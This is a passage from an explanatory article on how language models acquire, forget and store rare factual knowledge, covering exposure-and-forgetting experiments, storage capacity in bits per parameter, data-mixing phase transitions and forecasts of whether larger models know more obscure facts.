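All five models did worse on the obscure half. With about 7,500 questions in each half, chance alone could explain the differences for o3 and DeepSeek-V3.2, but not the larger differences for the other three. The effect may be small because the questions hint at their answers. For example, anyone told that a person could not have voted for a past president can suggest that the person was too young, without knowing the date of birth. Another possible reason is that the obscure half includes every entity below the midpoint in popularity, and many of these may not be very obscure.

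Toroghi and colleagues then checked the individual factual claims in the answers that had the right explanation. Wikidata or Wikipedia supported a smaller share of these claims when the entities were obscure. This suggests more invention, but the test is biased against the obscure half. The researchers defined obscure entities as those with few Wikidata statements, so a true claim about one is less likely to appear in the source used for checking.

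### Reading a popularity curve

The direction of these curves is trustworthy. Accuracy is lower when page views, votes or statement counts are lower, and also when the actual counts in open training text are lower. *Hubble*, which inserted facts at random, confirmed that repetition itself improves recall.

The steepness of the popularity curve is much less reliable. Suppose that one standard deviation more text about a fact (on a logarithmic scale) raises accuracy by 20 points, and that the logarithm of page views has a correlation of 0.7 with the logarithm of the amount of text. If popularity affects accuracy only through the amount of text, and the relationships are linear, one standard deviation more page views raises accuracy by 0.7 × 20 = 14 points, so the popularity curve is flatter than the frequency curve. But popularity can also be linked to clearer questions or easier guesses, as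 the Bengali results suggest, which would make the popularity curve steeper. Researchers can't tell which error is larger without the training text.

A popularity curve also can't be used to determine how many exposures a fact needs. Mallen and colleagues found that larger models gained most on subjects with more than 10,000 monthly views, but converting that figure into a number of documents requires counting them in a corpus, and the result would differ between corpora. Popularity is better suited to comparing models on the same questions, because each question has the same popularity for every model, even though the amount of training text about its subject may differ.

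## How repetition fixes a fact during training

*Hubble* showed that repeating a fact in the training text makes a model more likely to recall it. A few repetitions are often not enough, partly because each exposure raises the probability of the right answer only a little, and training on other text then undoes much of the gain.

### What one exposure does

When the sentence "Conti was born in Florence" appears in training, the training procedure calculates which small change in each parameter would make "Florence" more likely. Each update to the model, called a *step*, combines the changes calculated for a large batch of text. For the OLMo models, one batch contains 2,048 passages of 2,048 tokens each, or about 4 million tokens.

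In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues measured how exposure to a fact during pretraining affects what a model learns. To ensure the facts were new to the models, they had GPT-4 write 120 encyclopedia-style passages about invented subjects, such as the fortieth government of Mars under a statesman called Zorgon. They then resumed pretraining from saved copies of OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, adding the passages to the original data. Forty passages appeared once, another forty appeared ten times in identical wording, 100 steps apart, and the last forty appeared ten times in different paraphrases. After 1,000 steps, they stopped adding the passages and continued training for another 1,500.

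At each step, the researchers measured the probability the model gave to the final words of test sentences. Some came straight from a passage, some reworded it, and some required the model to combine several statements from the passage.

The probability jumped after each exposure and then sank again. Sentences taken straight from a passage gained most, and those that combined statements gained least. The first exposure had the largest effect, and later ones had roughly the same effect as each other. The larger model gained more per exposure than the smaller one. But a copy that had been trained on 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more than one trained on 170 billion, so models don't seem to get better at picking up new facts as pretraining goes on. Chang and colleagues suggest that a larger and more varied training set helps mainly because it repeats more facts often enough for the model to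 learn them.

### How the gain fades

To describe the forgetting, Chang and colleagues calculated what share of the total gain was left at each step after its last peak. The share fell by about the same amount every time the number of steps grew tenfold:

share lost between step t₁ and step t₂ ≈ a × log₁₀(t₂ / t₁).

For the 7-billion-parameter model, a ranged from 0.14 to 0.26, depending on the saved copy and the type of test. It was 0.23 for the copy saved after 500 billion tokens, when the model had read paraphrases and was tested on reworded sentences. At that rate, the model would lose 23% of the gain between steps 10 and 100, and another 23% between steps 100 and 1,000. Verbatim repetition of a passage produced larger gains than paraphrases, but these gains usually faded faster, and by step 2,000 the two methods had about the same effect.

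If the line continues, it reaches zero after 87 billion tokens in this case, or about 21,000 steps. Estimates for other conditions range from 72 billion to 1.1 trillion tokens. Chang and colleagues therefore propose a *learnability threshold*, a spacing between exposures beyond which the whole gain disappears before the next exposure. A model would never learn a fact with a wider spacing, however long it trained. It would accumulate facts with a closer spacing, learning the most frequent ones first. This fits Liu and colleagues' finding that the link between frequency and recall was already present in early saved copies of OLMo-7B and strengthened as training continued.

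The threshold also depends on the training setup. With batches one-sixteenth the size, the estimated point of complete loss came after only 2 to 9 billion tokens.

### An illustration with invented numbers

This example compares two facts about birthplaces, one that appears every 1,000 steps and one that appears every 100,000. For both, the right answer starts at a probability of 1%, and the model's wrong guess stays at 10%. Each exposure multiplies the probability of the right answer by four (two doublings). Each gain then fades separately, with a share of 1 − 0.23 × log₁₀(t) left after t steps. The 0.23 comes from Chang and colleagues, and the rest is made up.

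After 1,000 steps, 31% of a gain is left (1 − 0.23 × 3). After 100,000 steps, the formula gives a negative number, so none of the gain is left.

| Exposures so far | Every 1,000 steps: right after the exposure | Every 1,000 steps: just before the next | Every 100,000 steps: right after the exposure | Every 100,000 steps: just before the next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 1.5% | 4% | 1% |
| 5 | 14% | 4.4% | 4% | 1% |
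| 10 | 33% | 9.1% | 4% | 1% |
| 23 or more | 62% | 16% | 4% | 1% |

After about a dozen exposures, the first fact stays more probable than the wrong guess, so the model's top answer changes permanently, even though the fact's probability has risen gradually. The second fact starts again from 1% each time and never becomes more probable than the wrong guess.

Models also learn rare facts poorly when the gap between exposures is well below the threshold. In this example, a gain takes about 22,000 steps to disappear, but a fact that appears every 10,000 steps has a probability of only 1.1% just before each exposure.

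*Learning Under Forgetting* (2026) simulates the same kind of process for 10,000 separate memories whose exposures follow a Zipf-like curve. Every memory loses 1.5% of its strength at regular intervals instead of fading logarithmically. The outcome is similar, with frequently refreshed memories approaching full strength and rarely refreshed ones falling short. The simulation involves no text, so it confirms only that gain and decay are enough to produce such a split.

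### How firm the threshold is

The learnability threshold is a hypothesis that rests on a long extrapolation. Chang and colleagues followed the fading for about 1,500 steps, while the line in the example above takes 21,000 steps to reach zero. Forgetting could level off before then, even though a falling straight line on a logarithmic scale must eventually reach zero. The researchers also measured only probabilities, not the answers the model would write. They warn that the true threshold may differ from their estimates and probably varies between types of fact.

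The results from *Hubble*, where the same insertions left a weaker memory in a larger corpus, are at least compatible with the estimates.

A forgotten fact may also leave a trace that speeds up later learning. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026), a model learned the identifiers of medical terms through further training. For terms on which the model already had some latent knowledge, the learning rate peaked at 21.1% of terms per pass through the data. For the other terms, it peaked later, at 9.7%. In *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026), models that continued pretraining on updated facts made only small, brief gains on entities that had been rare in their original training text, and never learned some of them.

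Both results suggest that earlier exposure makes later exposure more effective. But well-known terms and entities may be easier to learn for other reasons, and Chang and colleagues saw no such build-up over ten exposures.

### Three stages of learning

The models in Chang's experiment had already been trained on at least 168 billion tokens. To see how fact learning begins, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (*How do language models learn facts?*, 2025) trained a very small model, with 44 million parameters, from scratch on biographies of invented people. Each person had six attributes, including birthplace and employer. The researchers varied the wording every time and tested each person's facts in sentence patterns that the model had not seen for that person.

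At first, the model learned only general statistics, such as which cities are possible birthplaces. Its performance then plateaued for a long time at the best level possible without information about specific individuals. It started to learn who was born where only after this plateau. The plateau's length was almost proportional to the number of people, so it lasted longer when each person appeared less often per training step.

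Zucchet and colleagues trace the plateau to *attention*, the part of the network that determines which earlier words influence a prediction. To complete "Conti was born in", a model has to use the name. Until its attention focuses on names, the correction after a wrong answer spreads over irrelevant words and teaches the model little about the person. When the researchers gave a new model the attention patterns of a trained one, the plateau disappeared. They conclude that the final model does not retain data used before the plateau ends. If the same happens in real pretraining, very early exposures to a rare fact may be wasted.

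When some people appeared more often than others, the plateau was shorter, presumably because the model could learn from the frequent ones how to connect names with attributes. After the plateau, the imbalance became a drawback because the least frequent people took longest to learn.

The same experiments suggest that forgetting happens in the *feed-forward layers*, the parts of the network that link a name to its attributes. New links there seem to damage old ones. When Zucchet and colleagues trained the model on new people, it lost much of what it had learned about the old ones within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Its attention patterns hardly changed, and a simple network with no attention showed the same loss. Forgetting was more severe than in Chang's experiment, probably because the training text changed more abruptly.

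### When facts are a small share of the text

In pretraining, facts compete with a much larger amount of general text. Wikipedia, for instance, makes up less than 0.1% of the tokens in OLMo 2's training data. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) studied this competition by mixing invented biographies with educational web pages in different proportions.

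Knowledge jumped suddenly as the share of biographies in the text grew, rather than rising steadily as they had expected. They call this jump a *phase transition*. A model with 70 million parameters, trained on biographies of 320,000 people, learned almost nothing when the biographies made up 25% of the text or less, and began to improve only above 30%. A model with 410 million parameters, trained on biographies of 1.28 million people, went from near zero accuracy at a share of 30% to 80% at a share of 40%. Longer training barely helped. At a share of 20%, the smaller model was trained on each biography about 3,000 times and still scored near zero.

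Gu and colleagues explain this by limited room in the model. Training favours whatever reduces the total prediction error most. Storing a fact reduces the error only when that fact comes up, whereas a general pattern of web text is useful much more often. As long as more room for web text reduces the error by a larger amount, the biographies get none. Larger models have already captured the most useful patterns, so rarer facts become worth storing. The theory gives the minimum frequency at which a model of size M stores a fact as

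f ∝ 1 / M^(α + 1),

where α describes how quickly the error on web text falls as models grow. The researchers estimated α + 1 at 1.28 from that error and measured 1.15 in a direct test. At 1.15, a model ten times larger can learn facts that are about 14 times rarer.

The clearest evidence that a fact must appear with a minimum frequency to be learned comes from an experiment in which Gu and colleagues removed some biographies from the training mix so that the rest appeared more often. With all 1.28 million biographies included, the 410-million-parameter model's accuracy was near zero. It rose to 24% when they kept a quarter of the biographies and to 40% when they kept 56%. At 62.5%, each biography was again too rare, and accuracy fell back to nearly zero.

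The theory behind this threshold assumes a fully trained model with too little capacity and leaves out forgetting, whereas Chang's threshold comes from forgetting, with no limit on capacity. In the run with 3,000 exposures, a biography appeared about once every 170 million tokens, an interval about 500 times shorter than Chang's estimate of 87 billion. Model size could account for much of this gap, since Chang's model was 100 times larger and, by the measured relation, a model that size can learn facts about 200 times rarer.

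Sudden jumps like these are unlikely to be as clear in ordinary training. All the biographies in a mix had the same format and were about equally frequent, so they crossed the threshold together. Real facts differ in frequency and difficulty, as Gu and colleagues point out. If each fact has its own threshold, average accuracy can rise gradually with the number of documents, as Kandpal and colleagues found, even though individual facts are learned abruptly or not at all.

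### Why varied wording matters

A model can repeat a sentence and still be unable to use the fact in it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, showed this with biographies of 100,000 invented people. One of them, Anya Briar Forger, grew up in Princeton, studied at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and worked for Meta. Each person had one six-sentence biography with fixed wording. A model with 124 million parameters read each biography 540 times and could reproduce it almost perfectly.

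The researchers then trained the model briefly on questions about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and tested it on questions about the other half. It answered only 9.7% of these correctly, although it had been trained on all the biographies. A model with 682 million parameters also failed after training on each biography 1,350 times. With the same training settings, accuracy rose sharply when the training text contained several versions of each biography.

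| Versions of each biography | Correct answers about new people |
|---|---|
| One, with fixed wording and order | 9.7% |
| Five wordings, in the same order | 41% |
| One wording, in five different orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, in different orders | 96.6% |

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a simple classifier to read a person's attributes from the model's internal state at different points in the biography. With a single version of each biography, the classifier identified the employer only 2% of the time until just before the employer's name, where its accuracy jumped to almost 100%. The model had linked the employer to the preceding sentences about the birth date and university instead of to Anya, and a question that contains only her name doesn't include those sentences. With five shuffled versions, the classifier identified nearly all six attributes right after the person's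 name.

Birth dates support this explanation. They came directly after the name in every biography, and the model trained on only one version of each biography answered 33% of birth date questions correctly, a far higher share than for the other attributes. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) reports a related effect for repeated book excerpts. Models trained to fill in missing middles could hardly reproduce an excerpt when the researchers replaced its opening with other text.

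Chang's results seem to conflict with this, because identical copies and paraphrases ended up working about equally well. But the test sentences in that experiment supplied much of a passage's context, while a question often supplies only a name. The OLMo models had also been trained on varied text about many real people before the invented passages were introduced, which probably matters. When Allen-Zhu and Li included many varied biographies of some people in the training data, the model correctly answered more questions about people who had only one.

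The near-total failure in the first row of the table therefore probably overstates the problem for a large model trained on the web. Still, obscure subjects are the most likely to appear in only one wording, for example when dozens of websites copy the same short entry on a composer. Such copies add documents without adding the variety that made the biographies usable. Partly for this reason, some researchers propose rewriting rare documents before training.

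## How many facts a model can store

A model might also miss a rare fact because it has run out of *storage capacity*, which researchers measure in bits per parameter. Storing one of D equally likely values takes log₂ D bits, so a coin toss takes one bit and a birthplace drawn at random from 200 cities takes about 7.6.

### The bits in a biography

It is hard to say how much information a web page contains, so Allen-Zhu and Li measured capacity with invented biographies like those in their earlier study. For this 2024 sequel, they made up as many as 20 million people and chose their names and attributes at random. The *bit complexity* of such a set is the smallest number of bits that can record it. For N people, it is approximately

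N × [log₂(N₀ / N) + log₂(S₀)],

where N₀ is the number of possible names and S₀ is the number of possible combinations of attributes. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the bits for each attribute simply add up.

| Attribute | Options | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 12 × 28 × 200 = 67,200 | 16.04 |
| Birth city | 200 | 7.64 |
| University | 300 | 8.23 |
| Main subject of study | 100 | 6.64 |
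| Employer | 263 | 8.04 |
| Pronoun | 2 | 1.00 |
| Total | | 47.59 |

The biographies also mention the city where each person works. This costs nothing, because it is always the city of the employer's headquarters.

The term log₂(N₀ / N) is the number of bits per person needed to store which names are in use. There are 160 million possible names. With 1,000 people, there are 160,000 possible names for every real one, so each person's name takes about 17 bits. With 40 million people, one possible name in four is in use, so each name takes only 2 bits.

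Suppose a model has one billion parameters and stores 2 bits in each. The number of people it can hold follows in three steps:

1. The capacity is 1,000,000,000 × 2 = 2 billion bits.
2. Without the names, there is room for 2 billion / 47.6 = 42 million people.
3. At around 40 million people, each name adds 2 bits, which makes 49.6 bits per person and leaves room for 2 billion / 49.6 = 40 million people.

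The formula for names is an approximation that works best when possible names far outnumber people. The exact count gives 39 million.

Real facts can take fewer bits to store than these invented ones because a name often hints at the value. BERT-large gave Florence a probability of about 17% as Conti's birthplace. A model that starts from that guess needs only log₂(1 / 0.17) ≈ 2.6 more bits to store the fact.

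### What trained models hold

A model can also store part of a fact. If there are 200 possible birth cities and the model gives the right one a probability of p, it has stored log₂(200 × p) bits about the birthplace. That is 0 bits when p is 1/200, which is no better than chance. It is 4.3 bits when p is 10% and 7.6 bits when p is 100%. Allen-Zhu and Li add up these amounts for all the facts and names, then divide the total by the number of parameters. A model with 100 million parameters that holds 220 million bits stores 2.2 bits per parameter. They also proved that a model can't predict random facts well enough to reach a given total unless its parameters hold at least about that many bits.

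The experiments used GPT-2-type models with 1 million to 500 million parameters, trained on biographies of up to 10 million people. Each fact appeared 1,000 times, almost always in a new wording. For every size of data set, the best models stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and no model stored more than 2.3. The number of layers and their width made little difference. Models learned nearly all the facts when the biographies contained at most 1.8 bits of information per parameter, slightly less than the models could store.

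The models could use most of this information. After training on questions about half of the people, they could answer questions about the other half. Accuracy fell noticeably, by a factor of 1.2, only in models that were completely full. Models that had read a single fixed version of each biography stored almost as many bits, but such models can answer hardly any questions about people left out of the question training. Bits per parameter therefore measure how much a model has stored, which may be more than it can recall.

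Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks. They extrapolated the capacity from smaller models, and their figure for the amount of knowledge is a rough guess. They count 4.5 billion words in Wikipedia and at most 16 billion in textbooks, but say only that they believe these contain fewer than 14 billion bits.

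An estimate based on the paper's own biographies is higher. The printed example has 54 words and carries 47.6 bits, or about 0.88 bits per word. At that rate, 20.5 billion words would contain 18 billion bits. Wikipedia alone would contain about 4 billion, which would still fit easily in the model.

### What changes the capacity

With 100 exposures per fact instead of 1,000, the best models stored about 1 bit per parameter. Model design also mattered more. Models built like Llama and Mistral, two widely used open families, stored as much as GPT-2 at 1,000 exposures but 1.3 times less at 100. Allen-Zhu and Li traced this gap to a type of feed-forward layer that learns more slowly.

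Developers often shrink a trained model by rounding its parameters, which is called *quantisation*. Allen-Zhu and Li found that rounding 16-bit parameters to 8 bits (int8) barely reduced capacity, which stayed at about 2 bits per parameter. Rounding to 4 bits (int4) reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter. An int4 model therefore stores less knowledge per gigabyte than an int8 model, because it uses 0.7 out of every 4 bits rather than 2 out of every 8. Allen-Zhu and Li rounded the parameters only after training, and they suggest that a good int4 model may need to account for rounding during training.

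A *mixture-of-experts* model contains many blocks of parameters, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. The test models had 32 experts per layer and used 8.8% of their parameters for each token. Counting all the experts, their capacity per parameter was only 1.3 times lower than an ordinary model's after 1,000 exposures to each fact, and 1.5 times lower after 100. The total number of parameters is therefore a much better guide to how many facts such a model can store than the number it uses for each token.

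The largest loss of capacity came from adding junk text. Allen-Zhu and Li filled seven eighths of the training text with biographies of 100 million other people, each mentioned so rarely that the model learned practically nothing about them. The useful biographies still appeared 100 times each, but the model's capacity to store them fell by a factor of 20. Longer training recovered most of the loss. Compared with 100 exposures and no junk text, capacity was 3 times lower at 300 exposures and 1.3 times lower at 1,000.

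Putting a marker in front of every useful biography, like adding "wikipedia.org" to every Wikipedia article, reduced the loss in storage capacity at 100 exposures from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. The model had no advance information that the marker meant useful text.

The last column of the table shows the bit-complexity formula applied to a model with a billion parameters. Allen-Zhu and Li tested the effect of junk text with at most a million people in the useful text, so the figures for junk text are extrapolated far beyond that range.

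| Conditions | Bits per parameter | People stored |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 exposures, 16-bit or int8 | 2 | 40 million |
| 1,000 exposures, 32 experts | 1.54 | 31 million |
| 1,000 exposures, int4 | 0.7 | 14 million |
| 1,000 exposures, 7/8 junk | 0.77 | 15 million |
| 100 exposures | 1 | 20 million |
| 100 exposures, 7/8 junk, useful text marked | 0.5 | 10 million |
| 100 exposures, 7/8 junk | 0.05 | 0.9 million |

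The harm seems to come from junk text that keeps presenting new details, which push the parameters in new directions, and not from the model forgetting more because the useful biographies are spaced further apart. When the researchers filled the same seven eighths with repeated text about just 1,000 people, the useful biographies were just as far apart, but the capacity for them did not fall at all.

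### Why another study found 3.6 bits

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured capacity using random data instead of facts. They trained models on sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits, so a sequence carries 704 bits. Because the data has no patterns to learn, a model can predict a token better than chance only if it has memorised something about the sequence. The researchers calculated how many bits the trained model would save in recording the data, and repeated this with larger and larger data sets until the total stopped rising.

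The amount stored stopped growing at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.86 million parameters stored 25 million bits. Training with 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra precision was not used to store data.

By this measure, a model's memory can be full even if the model can't reproduce a single sequence. If the same model spreads 25 million bits evenly over a million sequences, it stores only 25 of the 704 bits in each, which is too few to reproduce any of them.

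The estimates of 2 and 3.6 bits per parameter come from experiments that count different things. Morris and colleagues, who found 3.6, count everything the model retains about its data, while Allen-Zhu and Li, who found 2, count only names and attributes, although their model also has to learn how English sentences work and how to get from a name to an attribute. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), a study that uses factual knowledge to estimate the size of closed models, is therefore misleading when it describes 3.6 bits as a refinement of the earlier 2. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed the method of Morris and colleagues but had the models memorise random labels, and found only about 0.8 bits per parameter. Capacity figures thus depend on the task and the way of training, and 2 bits is the more relevant figure for factual questions.

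### Memorising Wikidata

In *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) counted whole facts instead of bits. They defined a model's capacity as the size of the largest set of facts from which it could reproduce at least 95% of the facts exactly. Most of their facts came from a table of 10 million Chinese companies, with entries such as the legal representative and the registered capital.

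Capacity rose in proportion to model size. It also rose with the number of passes through the data, steeply at first, and levelled off at about 1,000 passes. With fewer than about 35 passes, the model memorised hardly any facts accurately. Pretraining usually goes through most of its text only once or a few times, which is one reason to expect models to have trouble with rare facts.

The same straight-line relationship held for Wikidata facts. Lu and colleagues extended the line to estimate that memorising all 15 billion of them in 100 training passes would take about one trillion parameters, not counting the *embedding table*, which stores a list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. They consider this almost implausible in ordinary pretraining.

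That works out to 67 parameters per fact. At the 1 bit per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li found for 100 exposures, 67 parameters could store an entire invented biography. Wikidata facts probably take more bits to store, partly because their values are more varied. Specifying one of 100 million entities takes 27 bits, compared with 7.6 for one of 200 cities. The 95% requirement also excludes partial knowledge.

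The estimate is a long extrapolation, because the largest model Lu and colleagues trained had 308 million parameters outside the embedding table, less than 1/3,000 of the 1,000 billion. Models with trillions of parameters now exist, so size alone no longer makes the project implausible. The number of passes is a bigger obstacle. If each fact took 20 tokens, 100 passes would require 30 trillion tokens, not counting ordinary text. That is twice the 15 trillion tokens used to train one well-known 8-billion-parameter model.

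Lu and colleagues also found that learning both who represents a company and which company a person represents took as much capacity as learning two unrelated sets of facts, even though the two sets contain the same information. Models did save capacity when two attributes of the same company were closely related, such as its type and the code for that type.

### A challenge to the straight line

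In *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) argued that earlier studies had trained their models too briefly and with too little tuning. Basareh's team searched for the smallest model that could memorise a set of random facts perfectly. Their models had one layer and saw each fact up to 40,000 times, and every entity was a single token.

The measure of size was the model's *width*, the number of values it uses to represent each token. The smallest sufficient width for N facts was close to

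2.756 × ln(N + 80.6) − 10.09.

The formula gives a width of about 3 for 45 facts and about 20 for 49,920 facts, so a model storing over 1,000 times as many facts needs to be only six or seven times as wide. At the largest size, the model had 4,617 parameters outside the embedding table, or about 11 facts per parameter. This seems to contradict the rule that capacity grows in proportion to size.

The contradiction mostly disappears when the parameter count includes the embedding table. The 49,920 facts involved 16,640 entities and 3 relations, so the table had 16,643 rows. At a width of 19, it contained about 316,000 parameters, 99% of the model. Each fact's value is one of the 16,640 entities, which takes 14.02 bits to specify, so the facts total 700,000 bits. Dividing by all 321,000 parameters gives 2.18 bits per parameter. Basareh and colleagues report 2.04 to 2.19 for their six largest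 data sets, where the figure seems to level off.

So the rule of about 2 bits holds with 40 times as many exposures and much more careful tuning. The result also suggests that learning English is not the main reason Allen-Zhu and Li's figure is lower than that of Morris and colleagues, because these bare facts contain no sentences. However, requiring perfect recall may also have lowered the figure. It is unclear whether the formula for width would hold with a fixed vocabulary, as in ordinary language models, or beyond 50,000 facts.

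Better tuning did help models store redundant facts more efficiently. When Basareh and colleagues adjusted only the learning rate and batch size, their models needed the same width for facts with a regular structure as for unrelated ones, much like Lu's models. With full tuning, they needed less width when each relation also held in reverse, as with siblings, or when one relation followed from two others, as with grandmothers. The waste that Lu and colleagues observed may come partly from how they trained their models.

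### Enough room, but missing facts

By these figures, a model with 7 billion parameters can store the facts in English Wikipedia several times over. OLMo-7B is about that size, yet it got about a fifth of the English facts in Liu's test wrong, and most of those were not rare. The capacity estimate may still be roughly right, because it assumes that a model sees each fact hundreds of times and has little else to learn, and neither is true in pretraining.

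Few facts get hundreds of exposures. In the illustration at the start, 99% of the million entities had fewer than 100 mentions each, and those mentions had to cover every fact about the entity. Rare facts get too few exposures in pretraining, but being less frequent than other facts is not a problem in itself. Basareh and colleagues also tested facts whose frequencies followed Zipf's law, and the required width grew in much the same way as for equally frequent facts. However, even the rarest of these facts appeared in every batch, up to 40,000 times in all.

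Competing text makes this worse, and spare capacity can do little to help. Over 95% of the tokens in OLMo 2's training data come from the web, according to Gu and colleagues. Their 70-million-parameter model failed to learn 320,000 biographies even after about 3,000 exposures to each. If each biography carried about 48 bits, as in Allen-Zhu and Li's data, the full set held about 15 million bits. At 2 bits per parameter, the model had room for 140 million, about nine times as much.

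Allen-Zhu and Li's models, by contrast, recovered most of their capacity with longer training, even though only an eighth of the text was useful. This is probably because the rest consisted of random details that each appeared too rarely to learn, so it disrupted learning but gave the models nothing useful to store. Web text, however, is full of general patterns that take up capacity the model could otherwise use for facts.

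Other results also suggest that facts and general abilities compete for the same limited capacity. When Lu and colleagues trained a model on company facts together with a task such as judging the sentiment of product reviews, it memorised fewer of the facts. Morris and colleagues found that models trained on real text memorised individual passages until they reached capacity. With more text, they stored more of what passages have in common and less about each one.

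Commercial-scale models are far beyond that point. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can hold 29 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues put the training text of one such model at about 7 terabytes, nearly 2,000 times that capacity. Text compresses well, but not 2,000-fold, so the model has to lose most of the detail. Conti's birthplace is easy to lose, even though it would take only a few bits to store.

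## Whether larger models know more obscure facts

In 2022, Kandpal and colleagues found that larger models answered more questions about rare facts correctly, but the gains came so slowly that size alone seemed unlikely to close the gap. Their largest model had 176 billion parameters. The largest open models now have more than a trillion, but the companies behind the best-known models mostly keep the sizes secret, so researchers can only partly test the forecast against later models.

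### The forecast from BLOOM

The researchers plotted accuracy against the logarithm of model size for the BLOOM models, using only the questions in Natural Questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. The points lay close to a straight line, which accounted for 98% of the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.98). When they extended the line, it reached human accuracy at more than one quintillion (10¹⁸) parameters. The paper's introduction gives one quadrillion, a thousand times fewer. This may be a slip, or the lower figure may come from a different curve, because the required size varied between model families and question sets.

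A line of this kind has the form

A = α × log₁₀(N) + β,

where A is accuracy, N is the number of parameters and α is the gain from a tenfold increase in size. Solving for N puts the slope in an exponent, so a small change in α has an enormous effect on the forecast. Suppose a model with 176 billion parameters gets 10% of the rare questions right and the target is 50% (both percentages are invented).

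| Gain per tenfold increase | Tenfold increases needed | Parameters needed |
|---|---|---|
| 6 points | 6.7 | 820 quadrillion |
| 8 points | 5 | 18 quadrillion |
| 10 points | 4 | 1.8 quadrillion |
| 16 points | 2.5 | 56 trillion |

The largest BLOOM model is about 300 times the size of the smallest, and the forecast extends their trend to a model nearly six million times larger still. It assumes that the slope stays constant and that future developers use similar text and training methods. The target was also demanding, since the people whose performance set it had the relevant Wikipedia page in front of them.

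### Questions sorted by obscurity

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, a 2026 preprint by Bojie Li, chief scientist of the AI assistant company Pine AI, covers a much wider range of models. An AI agent did the coding and much of the writing under Li's direction, and he revised the paper after outside criticism. The revised version compares 93 open models from 19 developers, ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters.

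The idea grew out of an informal test in which Li spent three years asking each new model about Hackergame, an annual computer security contest at his university in China. In May 2024, GPT-4o recognized the contest but made up the names of its challenges. Nine months later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed 19 real challenges from the 2023 contest.

Li assembled 1,400 questions for the systematic version. Of these, 557 came from Wikidata, and many of those ask when places such as museums and sports clubs were founded. Another 345 name a computer scientist and ask for that person's research field and one paper, system, institution or co-author. GPT-5 wrote most of the rest, which are mainly easy.

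Li then sorted the questions into seven tiers of obscurity, using six reference models of increasing size. A question is in tier 4, for example, if Qwen 3 235B answered it correctly and Qwen 3 32B did not. None of the six models answered the tier 7 questions correctly. The last column of the table shows how much the open models' accuracy rose with each tenfold increase in parameters.

| Tier | Reference model that sets the tier | Parameters | Gain per tenfold increase |
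|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.5 billion | 7.2 points |
| 2 | Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.6 billion | 14.4 points |
| 3 | Qwen 3 32B | 32 billion | 27.5 points |
| 4 | Qwen 3 235B | 235 billion | 29.7 points |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 22.4 points |
| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | undisclosed | 7.7 points |
| 7 | none | | 2.2 points |

The overall score, which is the average of a model's seven tier scores, rose by 15.9 points for each tenfold increase in parameters (R² = 0.91). The fitted line predicts a score of about 38% for a model with 7 billion parameters, 54% for one with 70 billion and 69% for one with 700 billion.

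The figure of 16 points therefore depends on the mix of questions. A test with only tier 4 questions would show a gain of 30 points, and one with only tier 7 questions would show a gain of 2. Li describes accuracy within each tier as an S-shaped curve that stays low until models reach a certain size, climbs steeply and then levels off. Seven such curves with different midpoints average out to roughly a straight line.

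This is a reason to doubt the BLOOM forecast. If accuracy on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents also follows an S-shaped curve, the BLOOM models may all have been on the lower part of the curve, where accuracy rises slowly and a straight line fits well but underestimates later gains. Li's results can't show whether accuracy on these questions follows such a curve, because he did not count the training documents relevant to his questions.

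The way Li sorted the questions also produces some of this pattern. Tier 4 consists of questions that a model with 235 billion parameters got right and one with 32 billion got wrong, so accuracy on it is almost bound to rise between those sizes. He also dropped about 15% of the candidate questions because a smaller reference model had answered them correctly and a larger one had not. He treated these questions as ambiguous, but some may have been real exceptions to the rule that larger models know more.

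The overall trend probably doesn't depend on this sorting. Li collected published scores on SimpleQA, a separate set of short factual questions from OpenAI, for ten open models. Their accuracy also rose with the logarithm of size, with an R² of 0.90. But developers often train larger models on more text, so some of the apparent effect of size may come from the extra data.

For the 41 mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters predicted accuracy better (R² of 0.67) than the number active for each token (0.41). This agrees with the capacity experiments of Allen-Zhu and Li, but the difference in R² overstates the gap. In *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* (2026), Benjamin Sturgeon and Lawrence Chan point out that most of these models have between 10 and 40 billion active parameters, a narrow range that lowers R². When they compared typical errors in predicting a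 model's size, the active count was only 13% worse than the total.

### What the strongest models know

GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from spring 2026, scored 82.6% overall. On tier 6 it scored 67.4%, compared with 43.9% for GPT-5 and 20.3% for Claude Opus 4.7. Li leaves Gemini 3.1 Pro out of such comparisons because its correct answers define the tier. If GPT-5.5 scored about 25% on tier 7, as other leading models did, it must have averaged about 97% on the first five tiers.

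On tier 7, the typical model scored about 8% and the best ones 22% to 28%. These questions are very obscure. The computer scientists in tier 7 have a median of 325 citations, compared with 6,859 in tier 3. However, nine questions are too easy for the tier and could add up to 4.5 points to a score. Errors in the answer key lower scores instead, and a question with a wrong key tends to end up in tier 7 because models that know the right answer are marked wrong. When Li corrected the keys of five of these questions, all five moved down to tier 5.

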